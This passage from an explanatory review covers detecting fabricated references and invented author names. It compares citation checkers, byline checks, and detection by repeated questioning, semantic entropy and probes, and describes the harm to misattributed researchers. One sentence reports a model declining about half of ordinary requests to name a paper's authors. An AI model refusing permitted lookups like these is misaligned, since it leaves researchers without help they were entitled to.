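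*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports a small independent comparison of five open tools on 104 references from three documents. Badalova and Mayr checked each reference by hand and found problems in 33. One tool, described in *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026), searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It caught 31 of the 33 but also flagged 34 of the 71 sound references. Another tool, HalRef, flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the problematic ones, so its flags did not help distinguish between them in this test.

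### How often a flag is right

Even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the correct flags, because most references are real. Suppose that 0.4% of 100,000 references are fabricated, about the rate that *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimated for new arXiv papers in August 2025. A checker that catches 90% of the 400 fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,600 real ones would produce 360 correct flags and 996 false alarms, so only about 27% of its flags would be right.

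If 2% of the references were fabricated, the same checker would produce 1,800 correct flags and 980 false alarms, so about 65% of its flags would be correct. As with default names, a flag is more likely to be correct where fabricated references are more common.

The next table applies the 0.4% rate to the published results. The results for the first four tools come from tests by their own developers, and those for the last five come from Badalova and Mayr's comparison.

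| Tool | False references caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAnchor, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81% | 1.9% | 15% |
| CiteTracer, from structured text | 99.8% | 3.3% | 11% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 3.7% | 10% |
| CiteAudit's program, on manuscripts | 95% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 0.9% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 0.8% |
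| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 0.8% |
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 0.8% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 0.4% |

The tools can't be fairly ranked from these results, because the test sets differ and the last five rows rest on only 71 sound references. No tool here comes close to the 1% false-alarm rate in the example. Kim and colleagues conclude that whether a conference can use a checker depends mostly on its false-alarm rate.

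The problem is worse when references lack identifiers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checked 27 papers and produced 1,334 warnings about whether references existed. Most came from PDFs whose references had no DOIs, so the program had to search by title.

### A staged check for dissertations

Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, propose a check that university examiners can carry out with an ordinary chatbot. The examiner first asks the chatbot to look for each reference in sources such as Crossref and Google Scholar and report whether it exists. For the references that exist, the examiner then asks for a table that marks the authors, year, venue, volume and pages as matching, partly matching or not matching. Finally, the examiner picks some of the references cited for the dissertation's main claims and reads them to check whether they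 support those claims.

The order saves effort because checking claims takes the most time and is pointless if the paper doesn't exist. False authors on a real paper would show up in the table.

In October 2026, Ali and Elawady reported a pilot with 100 references from student dissertations, in which they had planted ten non-existent works and ten real works with false details. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all ten non-existent works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 caught nine, missing one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. They gave no exact count for the false details, which include false authors, saying only that Claude found "several" of the ten. They also did not report how many of the other 80 references the chatbots wrongly flagged.

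The pilot therefore supports the method as a first check for works that don't exist, but provides little evidence of how well it checks names. An examiner should also ask for a link to each record and open it, because CiteAudit found that chatbots did not reliably run a verifiable search, even when told to.

### What human review adds

In the example with 100,000 references, people would have to check 1,356 flagged references, about one seventy-fourth of the work of checking them all. They could clear the 996 real references among them before anyone accused their authors. But they would never see the 40 fabricated references that the checker had missed.

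Two conferences had people check automated flags before rejecting papers. ICLR (2026) reports that its screening system had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper before any rejection, and authors could appeal. ACL, a language-processing conference, had experts review every automated flag before it rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted.

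Most flags at ICLR appear to have been false alarms. Ali and Elawady report that GPTZero flagged 9,000 of about 700,000 references in the submissions for manual checking. Li and colleagues collected 807 false references that the conference had confirmed in 647 rejected submissions, equal to 9% of the number flagged. The true share may be higher, since the conference may not have listed every false reference in each paper.

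People can also recognize when a program has compared a reference with the wrong paper. Denny and colleagues started with 1,278 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the record. They discarded 450 before examining the names, because the program had linked each one to a different publication with a similar title.

Reviewers still need a clear rule for names. *HalluCitation Matters* counted a reference as false only if reviewers found no corresponding work or if at least two main details, such as title and authors, matched no reliable source. The QSYM answer would pass under that rule because only the author names were wrong. Human-checked answer keys can also contain mistakes. When Kim and colleagues audited the labels in part of their own test set, they reclassified 27 papers as real.

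### Names that are hard to match

A checker has to accept "K. Shi" for "Kaiwen Shi", but if it compares only surnames and initials, it will also accept "Kexin Shi". Neralla and colleagues' own reference list contains errors of this kind. Their reference to CiteAudit begins with Zhengqing Yuan, Kexin Shi and Zhaonan Zhang, but the paper's first three authors are Kaiwen Shi, Weixiang Sun and Zheyuan Zhang. A check of surnames and initials would flag Yuan as false and Sun as missing but accept Kexin Shi and Zhaonan Zhang.

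An earlier version of CiteAudit might have listed Yuan as an author, but that wouldn't easily explain the altered given names. They resemble an error Abbonato describes, in which guessed first names replace initials. The reference alone can't show whether a person or a model made the guess.

Different versions of a paper can list different authors. Tong and colleagues credit HALLMARK to Reizinger and Brendel and give it a different subtitle, probably because they used an earlier version. The current version also lists Kayoon Kim, as first author. A reference to either version may be correct, so the checker in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* also compares references with earlier arXiv versions.

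Accents and transliteration cause false alarms too. ATOM3D's second author, Martin Vögele, might appear elsewhere as "Vogele" or "Voegele", and removing the accent gives only the first spelling. A Chinese or Russian name can have several correct spellings in Latin letters, and a Chinese surname may come first or last. Any rule loose enough to accept all these forms will sometimes match a different person's name.

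Checks on multi-part surnames can fail earlier, when the program parses the name. Simon Garcia de Gonzalo co-wrote *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*. A program that takes the last word as the surname will look for "Gonzalo", while a database may list the name under "Garcia de Gonzalo". A good checker should send such cases to a person, as CiteTracer does with its "potential" class, although some false references then get no firm verdict. In a second set of 150 confirmed false references, from another conference, CiteTracer put 17 in that class because the names might have been variants.

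Sometimes a careful reader cannot tell who a name refers to. Denny and colleagues found a reference that credits a real paper on the programming assistant Copilot to Di Yang, Stuart MacNeil and Andrew Petersen, none of whom wrote it. "Stuart MacNeil" looks like a garbled version of a well-known scholar's name, so it could count as an invented author or as a real one whose name was misspelled and wrongly credited.

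### Checking a byline

A new paper's byline can't be checked against an earlier record of that paper, because the record is made from the paper. The tests above covered only references, so they don't provide detection or false-alarm rates for bylines. The steps below are based on what each kind of evidence can show.

A checker examining the paper that places "Elara Voss" at the Max Planck Society would first search her publication history for earlier papers in the same field, at the same institution and with coauthors who can be traced separately. An author page alone is not enough to show that a researcher exists. A short list of papers in one field is more credible than a long list on unrelated subjects, like the one under "Mei-Lin Zhang".

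Next, the checker would look for an ORCID iD and open the record. An iD is weak evidence of who someone is, and one typed into a manuscript doesn't even show that the author controls the account. A journal can confirm this by having the author sign in to ORCID during submission. ORCID also shows who added each item to a record. A job added by a university is much better evidence of the affiliation than one added by the account's owner.

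A ROR ID helps to check the institution. The Max Planck Society is a real organisation, so this check would not flag "Elara Voss". The next step is to look for her on the institution's own website. The Society has more than 80 institutes, so a byline that names only the Society gives the checker no obvious staff list to consult. The journal could ask which institute employs her and then look there.

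Finally, the checker can write to the listed author. The address should come from the institution's website, because the one on the paper may be false, as it was for several professors whose names dubious journals had misused. A reply from a university address shows that somebody has an account there, but some universities give addresses to students, visitors and former staff. The reply also does not confirm the coauthors.

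As when checking a reference, all the evidence has to concern the same person. One real Elena Vasquez may have an ORCID iD, another may work at the stated university, and a third may have published in the right field. Together, their records might make a false byline look well supported.

### When the databases have nothing

A missing record is especially weak evidence against an author, because every researcher has a first paper. If one author in ten were publishing for the first time and one in a thousand were invented, a search for earlier papers that flagged every invented author would also flag about 100 real people for each invented one. The search could also miss invented authors who already have papers, such as the "Elena Vasquez" named in the fabricated Zenodo records, which all have real DOIs.

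Small institutions have the same problem. ROR generally lists whole organisations, not their departments, so a real laboratory may have no entry. A new company or a small clinic may also be missing, and an independent researcher may have no institution to list. If an institution has changed its name, an old byline may not match its current website. ROR records can include former names and link an organisation to its successor, but only if someone has added that information.

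For references, Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a work only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it. If just one database lacks it, they recommend having a person check the reference. The same approach suits bylines. If a staff list should include the author but doesn't, that is a reason to contact the institution. A first-time author with no publications or ORCID iD may need a supervisor or coauthor to confirm who they are.

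## Tests of detecting invented names from the model itself

A database check fails when the database has no record of a person. Other methods look for signs of invention in a language model's answers or internal activity, without using a bibliographic database. They measure the model's certainty about a name or its familiarity with it, so they work only to the extent that certainty and familiarity correlate with truth.

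### Asking the same question in separate sessions

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, checked references for consistency, much as detectives interview witnesses separately to see whether their accounts agree. If a model has learned who wrote a paper, its answers should name the same authors every time, whereas the names should change if it is guessing.

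Six models each suggested five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. A title counted as real if a Bing search found an exact match. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99.

The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. In *direct questions*, they asked whether the reference exists. One version contained only this question, a second mentioned that a language model had produced the reference, and a third also showed other references for comparison. The model answered each version ten times, and the score was the share of yes answers. In *indirect questions*, they asked who wrote the reference. The model answered three times in separate sessions, then estimated how much the lists of names overlapped.

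Their example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". One answer listed Mark Braverman and three others, another listed Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, and another listed Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff. The answers have no names in common, so the title looks false.

### Three author lists for one paper

Answers often agree only in part. Suppose we ask a model three times who wrote QSYM and get these made-up replies:

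| Session | Authors named |
|---|---|
| 1 | Insu Yun, Sangho Lee, Taesoo Kim |
| 2 | Insu Yun, Sangho Lee, Meng Xu |
| 3 | Insu Yun, Maverick Woo, Il Paek |

One way to measure the overlap between two lists is to divide the number of shared names by the number of different names across both. The first two lists share two of four names (50%). The third shares one of five names with each of the others (20%). The average is 30%, which might lead us to reject QSYM as invented, although it is a real paper.

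We learn more about the authors by counting each name separately. Yun appears in all three lists, Lee in two, and the other four names in one each. We would be right to trust Yun and Lee and to doubt Woo and Paek, but Kim and Xu would look just as doubtful, although both are real authors. We should also compare the new answers with the reference we are checking. If the reference lists "Sang Kil Yun", three answers of "Insu Yun" are a good reason to look up the paper.

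Agrawal and colleagues tested only whether the method identifies false titles. Nobody seems to have measured how well it identifies false authors on real papers.

### Results on the models of 2023

The six models invented between 47% (GPT-4) and 77% (Llama 2 13B) of their titles. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a method scores a random real title above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For GPT-4, the indirect question reached 0.88 and the simplest direct question 0.89. The indirect question did better than the direct ones for GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama model, and averaging the scores from both kinds of question worked best for every model. Neither kind worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

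The researchers also published the indirect scores of 30 random real titles and 30 random false ones for each of two models:

| Agreement between the author lists | GPT-4, real titles | GPT-4, false titles | GPT-3.5, real titles | GPT-3.5, false titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Partial | 9 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| None | 2 | 26 | 8 | 23 |

Complete agreement between author lists was strong evidence that a title was real, but complete disagreement was weaker evidence that it was false, especially for GPT-3.5, whose lists shared no names for 8 of the 30 real titles.

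These models are now several generations old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on the strongest current ones. In the nearest equivalent, Naser found that references a model gave in at least two of three runs were usually real, but Naser repeated the request for references and did not ask the model who wrote them.

Newer models may also need a different scoring rule. Agrawal and colleagues gave a score of zero whenever a model did not return a list of authors. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, and under this rule each refusal would make a real paper look invented. A better rule would count a refusal as no evidence either way.

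### Semantic entropy

A model can phrase the same fact in several ways, which makes its answers harder to compare. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer to a question about the capital of France. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure called *semantic entropy* that ignores differences in wording. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.

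The simplest version needs only the text of the answers:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, it is 0.80. If all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30.

The QSYM example shows why the measure suits short answers. If we ask only for the first author, all three replies are "Insu Yun" and the entropy is 0. If we ask for the whole list, each reply forms its own group and the entropy is 1.10, the highest possible for three replies. The entropy would be the same if the lists had no names in common, so it doesn't reflect their partial agreement.

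Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on questions with one-sentence answers. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it identified wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning and 0.70 for a method that asked the model to judge its own answer.

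Checking a paragraph takes more work, because a model may mention someone's family in one version and their profession in another without being uncertain about either. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then sampled three new answers to each question. This method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it requires many extra model calls per paragraph.

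The program can also group answers incorrectly. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and so marked a correct date as doubtful. Author names would probably cause the same problem, since a program might put "K. Shi" and "Kaiwen Shi" in separate groups.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes using a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity, which takes less computation because it avoids repeated sampling.

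### Flagging names as the model writes them

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that checks each token (a word or part of a word) as a model writes it. They focused on entities, such as people, organisations, dates and citations, because it is clear where each one begins and ends.

To train the detector, the researchers needed long answers with the false parts marked. They asked open models detailed questions about scientific topics, famous people and court cases, including about 1,000 that asked for references. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for them and labeled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. An entity also had to be correct in context, so a real person credited with someone else's work should have counted as an error.

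A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia. Claude found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the facts the researchers had left unchanged. The researchers also counted entities as hallucinated when Claude could not verify them, so a real person with little online presence could be labeled as invented in the training data.

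The detector is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. At each token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers. The probe takes the list from a layer near the end of the network, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. A name's score is the highest probability among its tokens, so in principle a correct surname can't lower the score of a false given name. In a stronger version, the researchers also trained small additions to the model, called LoRA adapters.

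The next table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The detailed answers cover biographies, legal and medical topics, and requested citations. The last two columns show the share of hallucinated entities caught when each method wrongly flags 10% of the true ones.

| Type of text | Semantic entropy, AUC | Simple probe, AUC | Probe with adapters, AUC | Caught by semantic entropy | Caught by probe with adapters |
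|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 29% | 78% |
| Medical advice | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 26% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 55% | 95% |

The probes did best in every comparison, and their lead was largest on long text, where semantic entropy is weakest. In a smaller Llama model, whose answers contained many people and organisations, the probes were about equally accurate across types of entity. Asking the models whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked fairly well for trivia (AUC 0.81–0.89) but poorly for long answers (0.58–0.68).

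Even so, a user would see many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 names in detailed answers were false, the stronger probe would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 true ones.

### One model reading another's text

A probe can also check text its own model did not write, if that text is run through the model. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five open models and tested each probe on the other models' answers. The AUC was usually only 0.02–0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. Probes on larger models were better detectors, and errors in text from smaller models were easier to detect. The researchers suggest that a large model may state true facts that a smaller one has never learned.

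These results suggest that the probe does not rely on an internal trace left by guessing the name, because a model that only reads the text has not guessed. The probe may mainly detect whether a name is familiar and fits its context, much like the known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) also has a separate open model read the text, but looks for claims that a supplied passage does not support. That would help check a summary of a paper, but not whether an author exists.

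### Probes for author lists

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on authors. The researchers collected about 108,000 references that nine open models had written from memory and checked each field separately. Authors were the least accurate field for almost every model. When asked for 15 references at once, no model got the authors right more than 14% of the time.

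The researchers then fed the references back into one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained a separate probe for each field. The author probe distinguished correct from incorrect author lists with an AUC of up to 0.94, the best result for any field. A probe trained on one field performed close to chance on the others, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.59, so a detector of false titles would be almost useless for detecting false authors, at least in this model.

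The author probe already worked well in the first few layers, before the model had done much processing, so it may rely partly on who the authors are. The researchers put all of a topic's references in either the training or the test data, but famous people write on several topics and could appear in both. The probe could therefore learn that certain names usually appear in correct references. A test with no authors shared between the two sets would show how much this matters.

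Naboulsi obtained a similar result with whole citations from an open model with 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on general true and false statements could not identify the model's fabricated citations (AUC 0.43), while a probe trained on citations reached an AUC of 0.89 on citations from questions it had not seen. Obeso and colleagues' probes transferred better and even detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, perhaps because their training data covered many kinds of facts. Training a probe on author lists is still the safer way to detect invented ones.

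### The same false name every time

Comparing answers can't expose an error that a model repeats. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title about exploratory data analysis, two of three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject. Such misattributions may be the hardest to detect by repeated questions, because a title strongly associated with a famous person will produce the same name every time.

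A default name such as "Aris Thorne" is another likely case, because a model that keeps supplying the name would make him look real.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer as the first. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that more than 68% of the errors models made with high confidence persisted through ten new samples. Agreement between samples was almost useless for identifying these errors, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.52 in two open models. The spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect consistent errors. They use "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, which is narrower than how most critics of "hallucination" use the word.

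*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that a model may be certain of a false answer even when it has learned the true one. In the same experiments, models also gave many correct answers with little certainty.

Probes can also miss some errors. Obeso and colleagues warn that some errors are false links between two real things, such as a real professor placed at the wrong university, so neither name is false by itself. They asked Claude to check affiliations but did not report those results separately.

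### True names that look uncertain

These tests can also mistake real but obscure authors for invented ones. Zhong and colleagues found that models rarely recall who wrote a little-cited paper, so asking about one repeatedly would probably produce a different list of names each time. Probes may have the same weakness, since hidden states also reflect how well known a paper is. A journal that treated a model's uncertainty as proof of invention would therefore cast suspicion mostly on little-known researchers.

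A model can't have learned who wrote a paper published after its training ended, so a low score for such a paper means only that someone should look up the record.

### Who can use these methods

A reader can open three new chats and ask in each one who wrote a paper, with web search and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations turned off so that it can't copy the answers from a web page or an earlier chat. But looking up the paper online is usually faster, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that publication indexes would detect false references more accurately. Repeated questions are more useful for checking whether a quoted expert exists when no database covers that person, though a real person with little online presence would still look doubtful.

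An editor usually doesn't know which model, if any, helped to write a manuscript. Repeated questions and the text-only version of semantic entropy work with any chatbot, but they measure what that chatbot knows. An editor with technical help could run the manuscript through an open model with a probe. The results would be less certain than the published tests suggest, because Obeso and colleagues tested only model-written text, and manuscripts cite many papers that are too recent or obscure for the model to know.

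Developers have the most options because they can read their own model's internal activity, which companies generally don't expose to outside users. Obeso and colleagues tried making Llama 3.3 70B stop and say that it did not know whenever a probe's score passed a threshold. On a set of short factual questions, this raised the accuracy of its answers from 28% to 50% but cut the share of questions it answered from 76% to 19%. Out of 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and correct ones from about 212 to 96. A developer could instead have the model search for each flagged name, which would take longer but might keep many of the correct answers.

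## Effects on readers, researchers and the scholarly record

Readers use authors' names to trace a claim to its source, to find someone they can ask about it and to judge whether that person knows the subject. A chemist who doubts a cited measurement can look up the paper or write to its authors. If the paper is real but the names are wrong, the chemist can still read it but may write to people who know nothing about the measurement. The chemist has no paper to read if that was invented too. Edward Tian, who runs GPTZero, told Goldman that references matter particularly in AI research, where results are hard to reproduce, because they let other researchers trace a result to something they can test.

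### Do references make a text more convincing?

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether references raise trust in a chatbot. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own on a website that passed the questions to ChatGPT. The site showed answers of up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number that displayed a web address when the mouse was over it. Some participants got addresses relevant to the answer, and others got addresses picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

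Answers without citations scored 7.73 on average, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The gain from adding a citation was statistically significant but small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. Using five citations instead of one made no significant difference.

The results for random citations are less convincing. In the main analysis, a citation added 0.39 points to the rating, but 0.27 points less if it was random. The paper concludes that even random citations raise trust, but the remaining gain of 0.13 points could be due to chance. The 0.27-point reduction is also doubtful. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (10%), and in the other answers they saw the same thing whether the citations were relevant or random. Those who uncovered a random address gave an average rating of 7.55, which could account for only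 about 0.06 points of the reduction. Much of the rest may come from differences between the groups of participants, especially as the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent.

Over half of the participants who saw citations never checked one, although they only had to move the mouse to do so.

This experiment used web addresses, not authors' names, so applying its findings to invented authors requires some inference. A random web address often looks wrong at a glance, whereas an invented reference has a plausible title and authors. Readers will therefore probably trust a text with invented references about as much as one with real references, at least until somebody searches for the works. The experiment also didn't vary authors' credentials or institutions, so it can't show how much a "Dr." or a university adds to a false expert's credibility.

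### What happens when readers find out

Ding and colleagues expected people who uncovered a random citation to trust the chatbot less, but these people's trust ratings did not fall significantly. Some may not have noticed that the citation was irrelevant, and users may also forgive a chatbot for mistakes that would damage a scientist's reputation.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in the person or organization that disclosed it. The loss was smaller among people who viewed AI favorably. It also describes a study by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its creator was labeled as using AI, but thought the labeled creators less qualified. Readers who take a false reference as a sign of AI use might similarly think worse of a human author while still believing the text.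 They might also react more strongly than these experiments suggest, because the authors in them had been open about using AI.

Evidence on trust in science as a whole is weaker still. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science says that such errors can create distrust in science, which is a reasonable expectation but not a measured effect. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the social resilience of science, describes it as contested whether generative AI raises or lowers trust overall.

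### People credited with work they did not do

Researchers often learn of a misattribution by accident. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that the *International Dental Journal* had cited one of his publications. Naddaf and Quill report that he did not recognize the reference. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the error on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and the dental journal corrected the reference in March.

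Some researchers learn that a paper has been falsely attributed to them when someone asks for a copy. A professor asked the education researchers Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for a 2023 article on instructional presence that they had never written. The reference named a real journal and had a false DOI. According to *Journal Submissions Riddled With AI-Created Fake Citations*, Hodges later reviewed a book proposal whose list of competing titles included, with a short summary, a book that he and Moore had supposedly edited for Springer.

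A false reference can also make someone appear to support an argument. According to Retraction Watch, the pharmaceutical article that credited Ivan Oransky with a non-existent piece in *Nature* criticized sites such as PubPeer as open to "misuse" and "hyper-skepticism". Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, which reports on errors and misconduct in research. A reader might take the reference as a sign that he shared some of the article's concerns.

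Even journal editors have published fake references. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an editorial that credits the sociologist John Skrentny with a 2025 article on self-censorship in the *Journal of Higher Education*. Skrentny said he had never published in that journal or submitted anything to it. The editorial also attributes a non-existent paper on academic freedom to Brendan Cantwell of Michigan State University.

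These people had to discover the error, deny the work and ask somebody to correct it. Many of those affected probably never find out, as Denny and colleagues suspect of the scholars in their audit. Models' preference for prominent names could also cost lesser-known researchers credit, although they would have no false reference to point to. In a theoretical article, Joel Blechinger of the University of Calgary argues that generative AI works against *citational justice*, which treats a citation as a form of recognition as well as a pointer to information.

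Real people who share a default name could also be harmed. Brzozowski and Chung found hundreds of ResearchGate records under such names. If a real Elena Vasquez applied for her first research job, an employer could find those papers among her own, or a screening program could treat her name as suspicious. This harm is plausible, but the examples so far concern invented people, not their namesakes.

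### Searching for papers that do not exist

False references also waste the time of anyone who tries to follow them. In Retraction Watch's *The case of the fake references in an ethics journal*, a reader named Moore describes choosing several references from an article as further reading and finding that they did not exist. Waite, a hospital librarian in Sheffield, found what she called "a preposterous number" in a Springer Nature article. When contacted, the author told Retraction Watch that the list had been submitted in error. The first replacement contained more non-existent sources, and only the next version had real ones.

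Library software can make the search longer. Tay explains that some publishing platforms add a library link to every reference. For a non-existent work, the link can open what looks like an ordinary catalogue record, with a button for requesting a copy from another library.

Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She runs each manuscript through plagiarism software, looks for references that match published ones only partly, and checks those by hand. She did not do this before 2025. These figures come from one journal, and no survey seems to have measured the total burden on editors or librarians.

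### "Education governance and datafication"

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh and a journal editor, was handling a manuscript that cited an article he had not written. The citation credited him with "Education governance and datafication", published in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. Williamson had published in that journal and worked on all three subjects in the title. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) describes his online search for the title. He first found it listed in a different journal, dated 2022, with Nelli Piattoeva as his coauthor. Williamson and Piattoeva have written together, but never for that journal.

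The paper had 43 citations on Google Scholar. Tay found that some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This suggests that people may have started the error by confusing two real papers or copying a careless reference. But Tay points out that the citing papers came from poor-quality sources, and their dates may be false.

*How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a study featured in Digital Humanities Now, reaches a different conclusion about the same reference, arguing that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The two versions Williamson found fit this explanation fairly well. Someone copying a reference would normally copy the journal too, whereas models building one from Williamson's usual subjects could produce the same rather generic title with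 different details. Each explanation may be right for some citations.

Google Scholar helped the paper look real by giving it a record marked "[CITATION]", as it does for some works that it finds only in reference lists. Tay suspects that such a record requires several papers to cite the same work. People can then find the record and cite the work, which raises its citation count. Language models rarely access the record directly, but they can find web pages that cite the paper, as ChatGPT did when Tay asked about it. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create records for unmatched references.

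A database that matches references too loosely may also attach a citation of an imaginary paper to a real one with a similar title. The real paper's citation count then rises although nobody cited it.

People can also spread a non-existent paper without using a language model. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) reports that "The art of writing a scientific article" had almost 400 citations in Web of Science, a major commercial index. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, tried to find the article and discovered that neither it nor its journal existed. Language models have made this problem easier to reproduce. Andrew Heiss found invented sources in students' papers and looked them up on Google Scholar. He told Rolling Stone that each time, he found dozens of published articles that relied on slight variations of the same made-up studies.

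A citation count doesn't show how much harm a non-existent paper has done. If 43 authors cite it in passing for something widely known, readers lose little beyond the time they spend looking for it. The harm is greater if the citation is the only support for a claim, and greater still when a review article repeats that claim. Tay warns that reviews can cite an unreliable paper repeatedly until its claims look like a consensus. Measuring the harm would require reading each passage that cites the paper.

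### Does one false reference discredit a paper?

After GPTZero published its list of false references in NeurIPS papers, the conference's board replied that the contents of those papers "are not necessarily invalidated" and that working out the implications would take significantly more effort (statement reproduced in Goldman). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of arXiv, took a much harsher view in May 2026. He argued that if authors clearly did not check what a language model wrote, "this means we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Cabanac compares a paper with hallucinated references to a plane flying with non-existent bolts.

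The board is right that false references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings, but this is a weak claim, because it would be true even if most of the affected papers were worthless. A proof can be valid even if the introduction cites an imaginary paper, and misspelling a coauthor's name does not change an experiment's results. Some false references also began as real ones. The authors who cited "Mineclip" in a NeurIPS paper had meant a real paper, and the dental journal's reference was a corrupted version of Cabanac's preprint. Brett Duane, an author on the dental paper, said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that the error did not affect the conclusions.

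Dietterich's argument concerns what a reader can infer from a false reference about the rest of a paper. A false reference shows that nobody checked the final version of that entry against the work it names, and the available evidence suggests that other mistakes are also more likely. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors can document how the error happened, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. More often, Graf said, hallucinated references reflect broader problems with the content. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found hallucinated references much more often in submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected than in those they accepted.

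Tian also told Goldman that about half of the NeurIPS papers with hallucinated references were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI. This is weaker evidence because it relies on AI-detection software, which critics have often faulted for flagging human writing as AI-generated, and because Tian did not give the share for NeurIPS papers without such references. Heavy use of AI also doesn't make a paper's results wrong.

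None of this shows that a typical affected paper has unreliable results. A direct test would compare the code, calculations and quotations in papers with one false reference to those in similar papers with none. No such comparison appears to exist. For now, "can't trust anything" makes more sense as a rule for a busy moderator than as a description of the papers, since arXiv does not formally review submissions and its moderators have few quick ways to tell careful from careless work.

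The number of false references and their purpose should also matter. Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after it could not verify 25 of its 46 references, according to Tay, and an article in which 12 of 14 references reportedly did not exist was also retracted. By contrast, most of the affected biomedical papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references.

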